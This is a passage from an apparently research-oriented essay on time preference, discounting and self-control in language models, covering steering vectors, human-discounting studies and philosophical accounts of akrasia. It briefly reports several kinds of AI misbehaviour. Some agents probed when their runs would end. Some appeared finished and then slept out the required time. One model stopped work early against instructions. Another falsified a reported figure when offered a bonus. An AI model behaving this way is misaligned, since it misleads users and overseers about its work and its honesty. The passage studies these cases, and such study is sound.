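Rios-Sialer and colleagues calculated their steering vector at layer 26, where the probe worked best, but it had the strongest effect when they added it at layers 19 to 22. They suggest that the model can still be redirected at those layers, whereas by layer 26 it has finished the relevant computation. The vector's fixed size may also contribute, since activations often grow from layer to layer, making the same vector relatively weaker in later layers.

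Steering at layer 22 reportedly raised the relative odds of the long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4 on 20 new questions. This figure comes from the average log-probability per token of each answer. The difference between the two averages rose by 1.22, from 0.17 to 1.39, and e^1.22 is about 3.4. The figure therefore describes how much likelier each token of the long-term answer became, on average, relative to the short-term one, not how much more often the model would choose that answer.

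The researchers also steered the model's replies to 13 open questions, such as how a team should handle a major challenge. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies from −10 for short-term to +10 for long-term. At layer 22 and a strength of 50, steering raised the average score by 2.2 points or lowered it by 4, depending on its direction. The scoring instructions gave weight to time-related keywords, so some of the shift may reflect a change in vocabulary. At a strength of 60, the output became incoherent.

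### From general answers to money

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* put a similar direction to a harder test. The researchers calculated the direction from 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer, such as whether a roadmap should consider the next 30 days or the next ten years. They then used it to steer the 64-layer Qwen3-32B while the model advised a user on whether to take money now or later. None of the 400 questions had this format.

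Each condition used the 768 combinations of amounts and delays described earlier. From the answers, the researchers estimated how large the delayed payment had to be, as a multiple of the immediate one, before the model would recommend waiting. The table shows the results at layer 40, averaged over delays from one hour to ten years.

| Steering | Later payment recommended | Multiple required |
|---|---|---|
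| Towards the short term | 36.3% | 8.34 |
| None | 54.7% | 2.67 |
| Towards the long term | 80.4% | 1.12 |

Steering had the largest effect at long delays. At ten years, the model steered towards the short term still chose the sooner payment when the later one was 100 times as large, which implies a discount rate of at least 58 percent a year. The model steered towards the long term chose to wait for less than 1.8 times the money, which implies a rate of about 6 percent. These multiples differ by a factor of more than 56, the largest gap at any of the 12 delays. The median gap was a factor of 4.9.

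Steering had a larger effect at long delays, which suggests that the direction involves time. A direction that only made the model say "now" more often would probably have had a similar effect at every delay. Random directions of the same size had smaller effects and didn't consistently push the model toward either choice, so the result isn't just an effect of disturbing the model's activations.

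At full strength, however, the push was very large, between 36 and 63 percent of the normal size of the activations, depending on the layer. When the model planned trips for 180 travel requests, moderate long-term steering increased the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed, while short-term steering reduced it. At the highest strength, long-term steering also made the plans worse. Greater patience shouldn't make plans worse, so the strongest push must have damaged something else.

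It is also unclear what the direction represents. Long-term answers in the training questions tend to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term ones more urgent and practical. A probe based on the direction correctly sorted 96 percent of new answers that contained time words, but only 77 percent of those that didn't. The researchers acknowledge that they may have steered a broader style of answer. They tested only one model, with its written reasoning turned off, and didn't check whether simply telling it to think long-term would have worked as well.

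### Discounting in a model that knew only arithmetic

Steering shows that researchers can change a model's discounting, but it doesn't show where the discounting came from. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, had already shown that some human-like patterns can arise without training on human text. They trained a tiny language model, with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations and no sentences about money or waiting. The equations, such as 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2, are the sums needed to add up payments at different delays.

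The researchers then turned real choices between sooner and later payments into equations, ran them through the model, and fitted a regression to predict people's choices from its activations. The table shows how much of the variation in two sets of human choices the regression explained, along with several comparisons. Llama 3 is a general language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

| Basis of the prediction | 221 people | 12,906 people |
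|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, realistic mix of numbers | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Arithmetic model, evenly spread numbers | 64.0% | 96.1% |
| Arithmetic model, realistic mix, scrambled answers | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Arithmetic model, untrained | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Hyperbolic discount function | 53.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3, activations from the question in words | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3, its own choices | 4.0% | 3.0% |

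The comparison with the hyperbolic function is uneven, because the regression can use hundreds of numbers from the activations while the function has only one discount rate to adjust. The test with scrambled answers is more informative, because even a model trained on those equations explained most of the variation. Correct arithmetic therefore accounts for only part of the result.

Zhu and colleagues also examined how the model represented discount factors from 0.99⁰ to 0.99³⁰. After they reduced the activations to a single scale, distant delays lay closer together than near ones, and a hyperbola with *k* = 0.08 fitted them best. This is within the usual human range, but the shape of the curve is better evidence than the value of *k*, because they had rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1.

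They may also have built some of the human pattern into the equations. They describe an annual discount factor of 0.85 as equivalent to 0.98 a month and 0.99 a day, but 0.99 a day compounds to less than 0.03 over a year. If they used these rounded figures, the equations discounted delays given in days far more steeply than delays given in years, much as people do.

Despite these problems, the study shows that a curve resembling human discounting can come from the way a network represents numbers. It doesn't show that large models get the curve this way, since they were also trained on a great deal of text about money, interest and impatience. But a human-like curve is weak evidence of a human-like motive, because the arithmetic model produced one just by completing equations, with no rewards to choose between.

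### Using information about time without preferring anything

If a probe can read time horizons from a model's activations, and steering along a direction changes the model's answers, that is good evidence that the model represents time horizons and that its answers can depend on them. To have a standing preference, the model would also have to favour either earlier or later rewards in a similar way across questions about money, health and work, without being told what to value, and some internal state would have to explain why.

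A model's choices can differ greatly from what its activations encode. Llama 3's activations could be used to predict nearly all the variation in one set of human choices, but its own choices explained only 3 percent of that variation. Similarly, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's activations arranged time horizons by length, but its choices in the deadline test followed list order.

In the region of layers that Rios-Sialer and colleagues identified, a probe could also detect with about 95 percent accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic steps already contained an error, so those layers aren't dedicated to patience either.

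Steering can also create a new tendency. If steering a model towards the long term makes it recommend waiting, the direction affects its advice, but the unsteered model may have had no consistent leaning. A better test would measure where the unsteered model's activations lie along the direction before it answers, then check whether that position predicts its choices on new topics and with the options in either order.

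### What a struggle between two motives would look like

Resisting temptation requires a conflict between a motive to wait and a continuing motive to take the reward at hand, not just a preference for the later reward. Neither study could have found this conflict in the form the marshmallow test requires, because the models made single choices and never had to keep waiting.

Copying activations from the deadline run at layers 22 and 23 made the model as uncertain as if it were choosing among about four equally likely tokens. At earlier layers it was almost sure of one option, and at later layers it was almost sure of the other. The uncertainty came from mixing activations from two runs that led to opposite answers, so although it looks like inner conflict, it doesn't show that the model hesitates when nobody interferes.

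A single direction from short-term to long-term can't reveal a conflict because it captures only the net pull. In the marshmallow task, an agent with a pull of 8 towards eating and 9 towards waiting has a net pull of 1 towards waiting, the same as an agent with pulls of 0 and 1. To show a conflict, researchers would have to find two separate signals and show that both are active at the same step of an ordinary run. The signal for eating should get stronger when the treat is more attractive, even in runs where the agent goes on to wait.

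Even finding separate signals for eating and waiting wouldn't be enough to show a struggle, because any program that compares two options has to represent both. In a struggle, the pull towards eating would keep affecting behaviour after the agent had judged waiting to be better. Weakening that pull should then make the agent less likely to give in at each step, and weakening the signal that supports waiting should make it more likely to, without changing the judgement in either case. The balance between the two signals should also start to shift before the agent gives in, which would let researchers predict when it will.

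Researchers would need to take the same measurements in a control task where eating earns nothing. If the supposed signal for eating is just as strong there, it probably reflects the word "marshmallow" or the persona's description. They would also have to compare the effect of weakening each signal with the effect of an equally large random change, since any large enough disturbance could make an agent stop waiting.

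## Whether resisting a reward means anything without hunger or felt time

Even if researchers found two competing signals inside a model, it would be unclear whether to call the result self-control. The children in Mischel's experiments liked the treats and had to sit through the wait. A language model has no appetite and may not experience time passing. Whether that matters depends on why people and animals discount delayed rewards, since only some of their reasons depend on having a body.

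### Why creatures discount

One reason is that a promised reward may never arrive. In 1998, Peter Sozou showed when a constant but unknown risk of this produces exactly a hyperbola. Suppose the chooser expects a daily risk of *k* on average but thinks small risks more likely than large ones. If these beliefs about the true risk λ (lambda) follow an exponential distribution, the reward's chance of surviving *D* days is

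∫ (1/*k*) e^(−λ/*k*) × e^(−λ*D*) dλ = 1 / (1 + *kD*)

where the integral runs over all values of λ from zero up. This is the hyperbolic discount function. An expected risk of 10 percent a day gives the chooser who preferred $60 now to $100 in ten days. If a payment survives for 30 days, this chooser's estimate of the daily risk falls to 2.5 percent.

This derivation doesn't require hunger, so it could apply to a language-model agent, whose run can crash, reach its step limit or be stopped by someone. In the 20-step marshmallow task, an agent that expected more than about a 3.4 percent chance of losing the run at each step would do best to eat immediately. Some agents seem to look into this risk. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a public investigation of agents, believed to come from internal OpenAI runs, that used an external signal to probe when their runs would end.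 A questionnaire about money has no such risk, because the model is not paid whatever it answers.

Waiting also takes time and energy that an animal could use for something else. Beran describes a comparison of 13 primate species by Jeffrey Stevens, in which a combined measure of body mass, absolute brain size, lifespan and home range predicted how long a species would wait, while group size and relative brain size did not. One explanation is that small animals burn energy faster and die sooner, so a delay uses a larger share of their energy and lifespan, but the combined measure can't separate the effect of metabolism from that of brain size.

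A model uses no energy between steps and doesn't age. Waiting still makes it give something up if its steps are limited or its environment changes while it computes. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) compares tasks that run in real time with versions that pause for the model. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra solved 66 percent of the paused tasks and 9 percent of the real-time ones. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a Gemini model wrote that it had ten seconds for a move in a board game, then spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates and ran out of time. The marshmallow test for agents arguably fails Beran's criterion for self-control because, unlike these tasks, it attached no real disadvantage to delay.

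A counterpart to appetite is harder to find in language models. In *Out of Control* (1996), George Loewenstein explained much impulsive behaviour by bodily states such as hunger, thirst and craving. These states grow stronger when whatever would satisfy them is close, and they make people neglect other concerns. People also tend to underestimate them in advance, which helps explain why someone can plan to skip dessert and then order it.

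Withholding a reward from a language model over many runs leaves it in the same state as giving it the reward. A prompt can describe hunger, and agents given a persona that craves sweets take the immediate reward more often, but that hunger is part of the instructions. A true counterpart to hunger would be an internal state that grows as the agent goes without a reward or gets closer to it, without any text describing that state, and makes the agent more likely to take the reward. Steering a model towards sooner rewards doesn't show that it has such a state, because the researcher causes the shift.

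In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave a different kind of reason for caring less about one's distant future. He argued that this can be reasonable because memories, intentions and character traits connect people to their later selves, and these connections weaken over the years.

Applying this to a model requires deciding who would receive the reward. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) lists several things that "I" could refer to in a model's output, including the underlying model, the running program and a single conversation. A single conversation will probably be over before a payment due in a month arrives, which would be a reason for extreme impatience. The underlying model will be the same in a month unless its developer changes it, so its links to its future self would not weaken.

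Parfit's idea applies best when an agent's task runs so long that its earliest steps no longer fit in the context window. But the agent's link to those steps breaks after a certain number of steps instead of fading over years. If this led the agent to discount later rewards, its discount function would probably drop suddenly.

### What a wait is for a language model

A model computes each token separately. Shanahan points out that the system can pause between two tokens for any length of time without affecting the output. The same is true between the steps of an agent's loop. In the marshmallow task, the program could report the end of minute 8 a millisecond or a year after reporting the end of minute 7. The model would read the same text and have the same chance of eating, because it doesn't need to compute anything between the two reports.

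*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes models as alternating between a standby state and an active one. A model that knew its own speed could in principle estimate how long it had been active from the number of tokens it had produced, but it could not measure time in standby this way because it produces no tokens then.

A longer stated delay does not necessarily make the model wait longer. Reading "in ten years" takes about as much computation as reading "in ten days", while 20 one-minute steps take far more than one 20-minute step. Some agents have even shortened their own wait with a sleep command. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on tasks for a set time. In 14 of the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs they classified, the agent appeared to finish and then issued a command to sleep. While the user waits out the remaining minutes, the agent processes only that command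 and its result.

Models get most of their information about elapsed time from text. Garikaparthi's *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models how long 68 tasks would take them. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also estimated 42 seconds for tasks it had just finished in about 8. Garikaparthi suggests that such models give durations that would be plausible for a person.

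Newer models do much better when they can read timestamps or other time cues. In the *AgentTime* study, GPT-5.6 Sol's time estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when the record of a finished run included the usual timestamps. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other cues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and to about 2.6 for both Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Models also handle limits counted in turns better than limits counted in seconds. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer. When the agents learned of their four-to-six-minute limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations. Adding the remaining time to each message raised this to 32 percent. When the limit was five to nine turns instead, they reached a deal in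 at least 98 percent.

The timed negotiations averaged 6.7 messages, so the agents had enough turns to agree. The simulated clock deducted time at 150 words a minute, and the prompts disclosed this rule, so the agents could have estimated the time left from the conversation. Even timestamps don't guarantee good decisions. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether agents would look up information again after enough time had passed. With timestamps, no model scored above 65 percent on agreement with human judgements, where guessing would score 50.

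*ChronoState* (2026) passes elapsed time to a model through a hidden channel instead of the visible prompt. A longer gap could change the model's behaviour, but only because the model would receive a different number.

None of this settles whether a model experiences time while it is computing. The psychologist William James contrasted ordinary consciousness, which takes in a little of the past and future, with a "glow-worm spark" that lights up only a single point. Shanahan argues that a model's experience need not be like that spark just because its computations are separate, since each token depends on the whole conversation so far and the model's task is to predict what comes next. He also suggests that for some systems there may be no further fact about how time feels to them. Any experience produced by the model's computation would still have to occur while the computation runs. It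 could vary with the number of tokens or steps, but not with the length of the pauses between them.

*The Other Mind* (2025) makes a stronger claim about human-like time in models. It reports that their sense of the distance between years follows the Weber-Fechner law, under which equal ratios, rather than equal differences, seem equally large. But a model could represent dates this way without any sense of how long a pause lasts. The researchers also found a corresponding pattern in the structure of human language, which suggests the models may have learned it there.

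A person can also face a delay without feeling it. Suppose a patient can take $60 before an operation under general anaesthetic or $100 on waking. The choice shows something about the patient's time preference, but the patient has nothing to resist while unconscious. The absence of felt time is therefore a much better reason to doubt that waiting involves resistance than to doubt that there is a preference between sooner and later rewards.

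### Three readings of a patient answer

A model that seems patient may be resisting nothing and only repeating what people write about waiting. Mazyaki and colleagues published some direct support for this view. They asked models when they would switch from a smaller, sooner payment to 20 cents in four weeks, then asked for an explanation. DeepSeek switched when the sooner payment fell to 14 cents. When asked how it knew that, it replied that it had no personal preferences, no "inherent sense of time" and no "use for money", and had modelled common human decisions.

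When asked the same questions again, DeepSeek switched at 16 cents and explained that both answers were normal for people. Qwen3 also changed its switching point and gave a similar explanation. Gemini first attributed its answer to a "personal valuation" of a 33 percent return, then called the answer hypothetical.

The imitation view can also explain talk of tiredness in the marshmallow task. Bogdanov and colleagues found that agents used words such as "should" and "must" about 1.5 times per 100 words when they gave in late, compared with 0.5 when they gave in early. They also used "I" and "my" more often in late failures, which the researchers compare with theories of depleted willpower in people. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the models learned such language from people. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tests 14 models on stories designed to distort the sense of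 time, similarly distinguishes between a person, who imagines the situation from experience, and a model, which "predicts what would feel longer to a person".

The main strength of this view is its simplicity. Models certainly learn to predict human text, and if that explains their answers, there is no reason to assume they also have a hidden appetite.

But DeepSeek's denial is weak evidence for it. If a model's claims to be tired are learned text, so are its claims to have no preferences. DeepSeek's explanation also probably didn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer, since it put the increase from 14 to 20 cents at about 30 percent when it is 43 percent.

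Defenders of the imitation view also have to explain why the models tested by Fish and colleagues accepted returns of a few percent, which many human respondents would refuse. They can reply that these models imitate financial advisers instead of survey respondents, but if a model can be imitating any kind of text, the view is consistent with almost any result.

Economists usually infer time preferences from choices alone. A pension fund can have a discount rate of 3 percent even though it feels neither hunger nor the passage of time. By this standard, a model with a stable discount function also has a time preference. Sozou's derivation supports this view because it produces a hyperbolic discount curve from beliefs about risk alone. If feelings aren't needed to explain that curve in a person, a model's lack of feelings is no reason to deny that it has such a curve.

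In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), both of the company Evolutionairy AI, defend a general version of this approach. They propose measuring stable dispositions in AI systems without assuming that the systems have human-like experiences. They warn against inferring an inner life from fluent behaviour, and against dismissing psychological organisation because a system isn't biological.

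A loan calculator set to 5 percent is a problem for the choice view. Its discount rate is stable and predicts every output, yet nobody would say that the calculator prefers anything. One difference between the calculator and the pension fund is that the fund acts to get the outcomes it ranks higher. Defenders of the choice view should therefore require more than consistent answers. The model's choices should have consequences, and it should give something up to get the later reward, including in tasks that never mention money or interest. Many models don't even answer consistently, since their choices change with the order of the options.

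On the role view, the time preference a model expresses belongs to the user or character it is choosing for. An actor can play a miser without being one, and a financial adviser who recommends taking cash now may be very patient. Most of the tests give the model someone to choose for, such as a survey participant, a user or a child who craves sweets.

Shanahan adds that a model keeps a range of possible characters open and that each answer narrows the range. If so, a prompt that describes no particular character should produce scattered answers, which fits DeepSeek's change from 14 to 16 cents.

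When Mazyaki and colleagues also told models to answer as an AI, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini gave patient answers. The researchers conclude that these models consider themselves future-oriented. On the role view, however, "an AI" is another character for the model to play, one that stories often portray as calculating and untroubled by waiting.

The role view has trouble explaining why models differ when they advise the same client. Fish and colleagues described the same user to 16 models, and the implied discount rates ranged from 3.8 to 11.4 percent a year, a difference the user can't explain. A defender could say that each company trains its model to play a different default assistant. In that case, the patience belongs to the product people use, and for most purposes it makes little difference whether one attributes it to the assistant or to the model.

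### Patience and self-control

A person who enjoys saving and isn't tempted to spend is patient without needing self-control, because self-control requires a conflict. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what is in conflict, so they would look for different things in a model.

The philosopher Alfred Mele describes the conflict in self-control as one between what people judge best and what they are most motivated to do. A dieter can judge it better to refuse a cake and still want the cake more. Self-control brings the dieter's actions into line with that judgement, and acting freely against it is called akrasia.

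Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), points out that temptation often changes a person's judgement. Dieters with cake in front of them may sincerely conclude that one slice will do no harm. If they eat it, they are doing what they think best, but they are still abandoning a resolution. Holton calls it weakness of will when a person gives up a resolution too readily, especially one made to resist that same temptation.

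The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes how hyperbolic discounting puts a person's preferences at different times in conflict. People can protect their long-term interests by treating each choice as a precedent for later ones. Suppose the hyperbolic chooser with *k* = 0.1 can take $60 now or $100 in ten days, and gets the same offer every 20 days. The table shows the total present value of each policy.

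| Offers decided together | Always take $60 | Always wait for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $50.00 |
| 2 | $80.00 | $75.00 |
| 3 | $92.00 | $91.67 |
| 4 | $100.57 | $104.17 |

Someone will always take the $60 when deciding on each offer as it comes, but will prefer to wait when deciding on at least four together. Grouping the offers doesn't change the choice of an exponential discounter, who ranks the two payments the same way in every pair.

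These accounts disagree about an agent that waits 15 steps in the marshmallow task, writes that eating now has more benefits than drawbacks, and eats. Mele wouldn't call this akrasia, because the agent did what it had just judged best. Holton might call it weakness of will, but only if the agent had made a resolution and dropped it without good reason. The task didn't include a prompt for a resolution, so the data can't show whether the agent did this.

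An agent that wrote "I should wait" and then ate would be a better candidate for akrasia. Such contradictory thoughts were rare in the study by Bogdanov and colleagues, appearing in 0.8 percent of early failures and 2.8 percent of late ones, and some of these agents may just have been weighing both sides.

Ainslie's method usually depends on remembering earlier lapses, which a model can't do if each run starts afresh. But the model's choice in one run is good evidence of what it will choose in thousands of other runs with the same prompt, so it could still treat the choice as a policy for all of them.

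### A trained habit against an instructed goal

If a model can have a conflict of this kind, one side might be a goal from its instructions and the other a habit from its training. Claude Fable 5.1 may have shown such a conflict in the *AgentTime* study. It was told to work for a full period, but when given the longest period requested for each task, it stopped early 89 percent of the time, typically after about a third of the period. It may have a habit of stopping when a task looks finished. But stopping brought no reward, so there is little reason to call it a temptation.

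*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model resists a reward, because breaking a rule in its scenarios brings an advantage. The paper built 248 scenarios and asked models about each one in two ways. In one scenario, Dana has to report a hospital's average emergency-room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, chose the honest figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 trials.

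In one in five of the scenarios that remained after screening, the model took an option it had judged wrong, which was more often than when there was no pressure to do so. Training seems to matter, because Meta's version of Llama 3.1 showed the same gap between judgement and action, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base model, did not. When the two models with a gap reasoned before acting, their choices moved back towards their judgements.

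It would be premature to call this a failure of self-control, because the judgement and the action came from separate conversations. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) raises a similar worry about beliefs, asking whether the conflicting states belong to one agent. Two runs that answer differently may be like two people who disagree, rather than one person acting against their own judgement. To show that kind of conflict, an agent would have to state its judgement and then act against it in the same run.

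The two questions also differed in that the model reasoned before giving its judgement but chose its action with a single letter. The versions without pressure used the same format, so this difference can't explain the whole gap. But it's still unclear whether reasoning helped the model resist a temptation or just corrected a hasty answer.

The stated judgement also may not be what the model really thinks best. Reblitz-Richardson tested cases in which following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, and reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule. The supposed better judgement may therefore be another trained habit, that of following stated rules. For a conflict between two habits to involve self-control, one of them has to express a goal that the agent keeps when the wording changes, returns to after a lapse and tries to protect in advance.

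Acting against a stated judgement isn't always a mistake. In Agolli's main example, an AI agent correctly finds a software security flaw. A reliable reviewer wrongly warns that such findings are usually defective, and the agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but still believes it. Agolli argues that the process that maintains a conclusion may respond to signs of good reasoning that the agent's self-assessment can't use. If so, always deferring to the self-assessment would make the agent less accurate.

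Agolli's argument concerns beliefs, but something similar could happen in a test of waiting. An agent might write that it should wait but take the smaller reward because another part of its processing has detected that the promise is unreliable. Counting this as a failure of self-control would repeat the mistake of faulting a child's self-control when the child had good reason to distrust the adult.

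### What would favour each view

The imitation view and the choice view differ on whether the source of a model's answers matters. On the choice view, a stable discount function that guides action is a preference even if the model learned it from human writing. On the role view, the answers express a preference, but not necessarily the model's. No experiment can settle whether the word "preference" should require feelings, but some results would make each view more convincing, provided that researchers rule out a simpler explanation.

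| Result | View it would favour | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Patience disappears when a task avoids familiar wording about money, treats and waiting | Imitation | The model didn't understand the new task |
| One discount function predicts costly choices across different tasks and roles | Choice | The model applied an interest rate from its prompt or training |
| Patience changes with the user or character, and different models agree once that person's preferences are known | Role | The prompt told every model what to choose |

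If an agent's preference reversed as a reward got closer, that would be evidence of the conflict Ainslie describes. Researchers could offer an agent a smaller reward at step 20 or a larger one at step 30, ask for its choice at the start, and ask again at step 20. The delay has to be measured in steps, because a longer pause between steps makes no difference to the model. The task should also use neutral points as rewards, since human writing contains many stories about people who abandon their plans when a treat is near. If the reversal appeared only when the task resembled those stories, it would favour the imitation view.

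An agent that restricted its own options in advance would provide stronger evidence of self-control. Ainslie showed in 1974 that this doesn't require language. Pigeons could peck a key for a small, immediate reward or get a larger one by leaving the key alone, and most almost always pecked. When they could prevent the tempting option from appearing by pecking a different key beforehand, three of ten pigeons consistently did so.

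An agent might have a good reason to remove its option to eat even if it feels no temptation. With a 1 percent chance of a mistaken answer at each of 20 steps, it would lose the second marshmallow 18 percent of the time, so removing the option is worth up to 0.18 of a marshmallow.

Researchers could separate habit from ordinary error by giving an agent two buttons that both end the wait for the same small reward. They would first train the agent to press one of them quickly, and the later prompt would not mention this training. If the larger reward is twice the small one and the habit raised the chance of giving in to 50 percent, disabling the habitual button would be worth up to half the small reward. An agent that gave up more reward to disable the habitual button than the neutral one would be protecting its goal against a habit that nobody had described to it. The choice view would explain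 this more easily than the imitation view.
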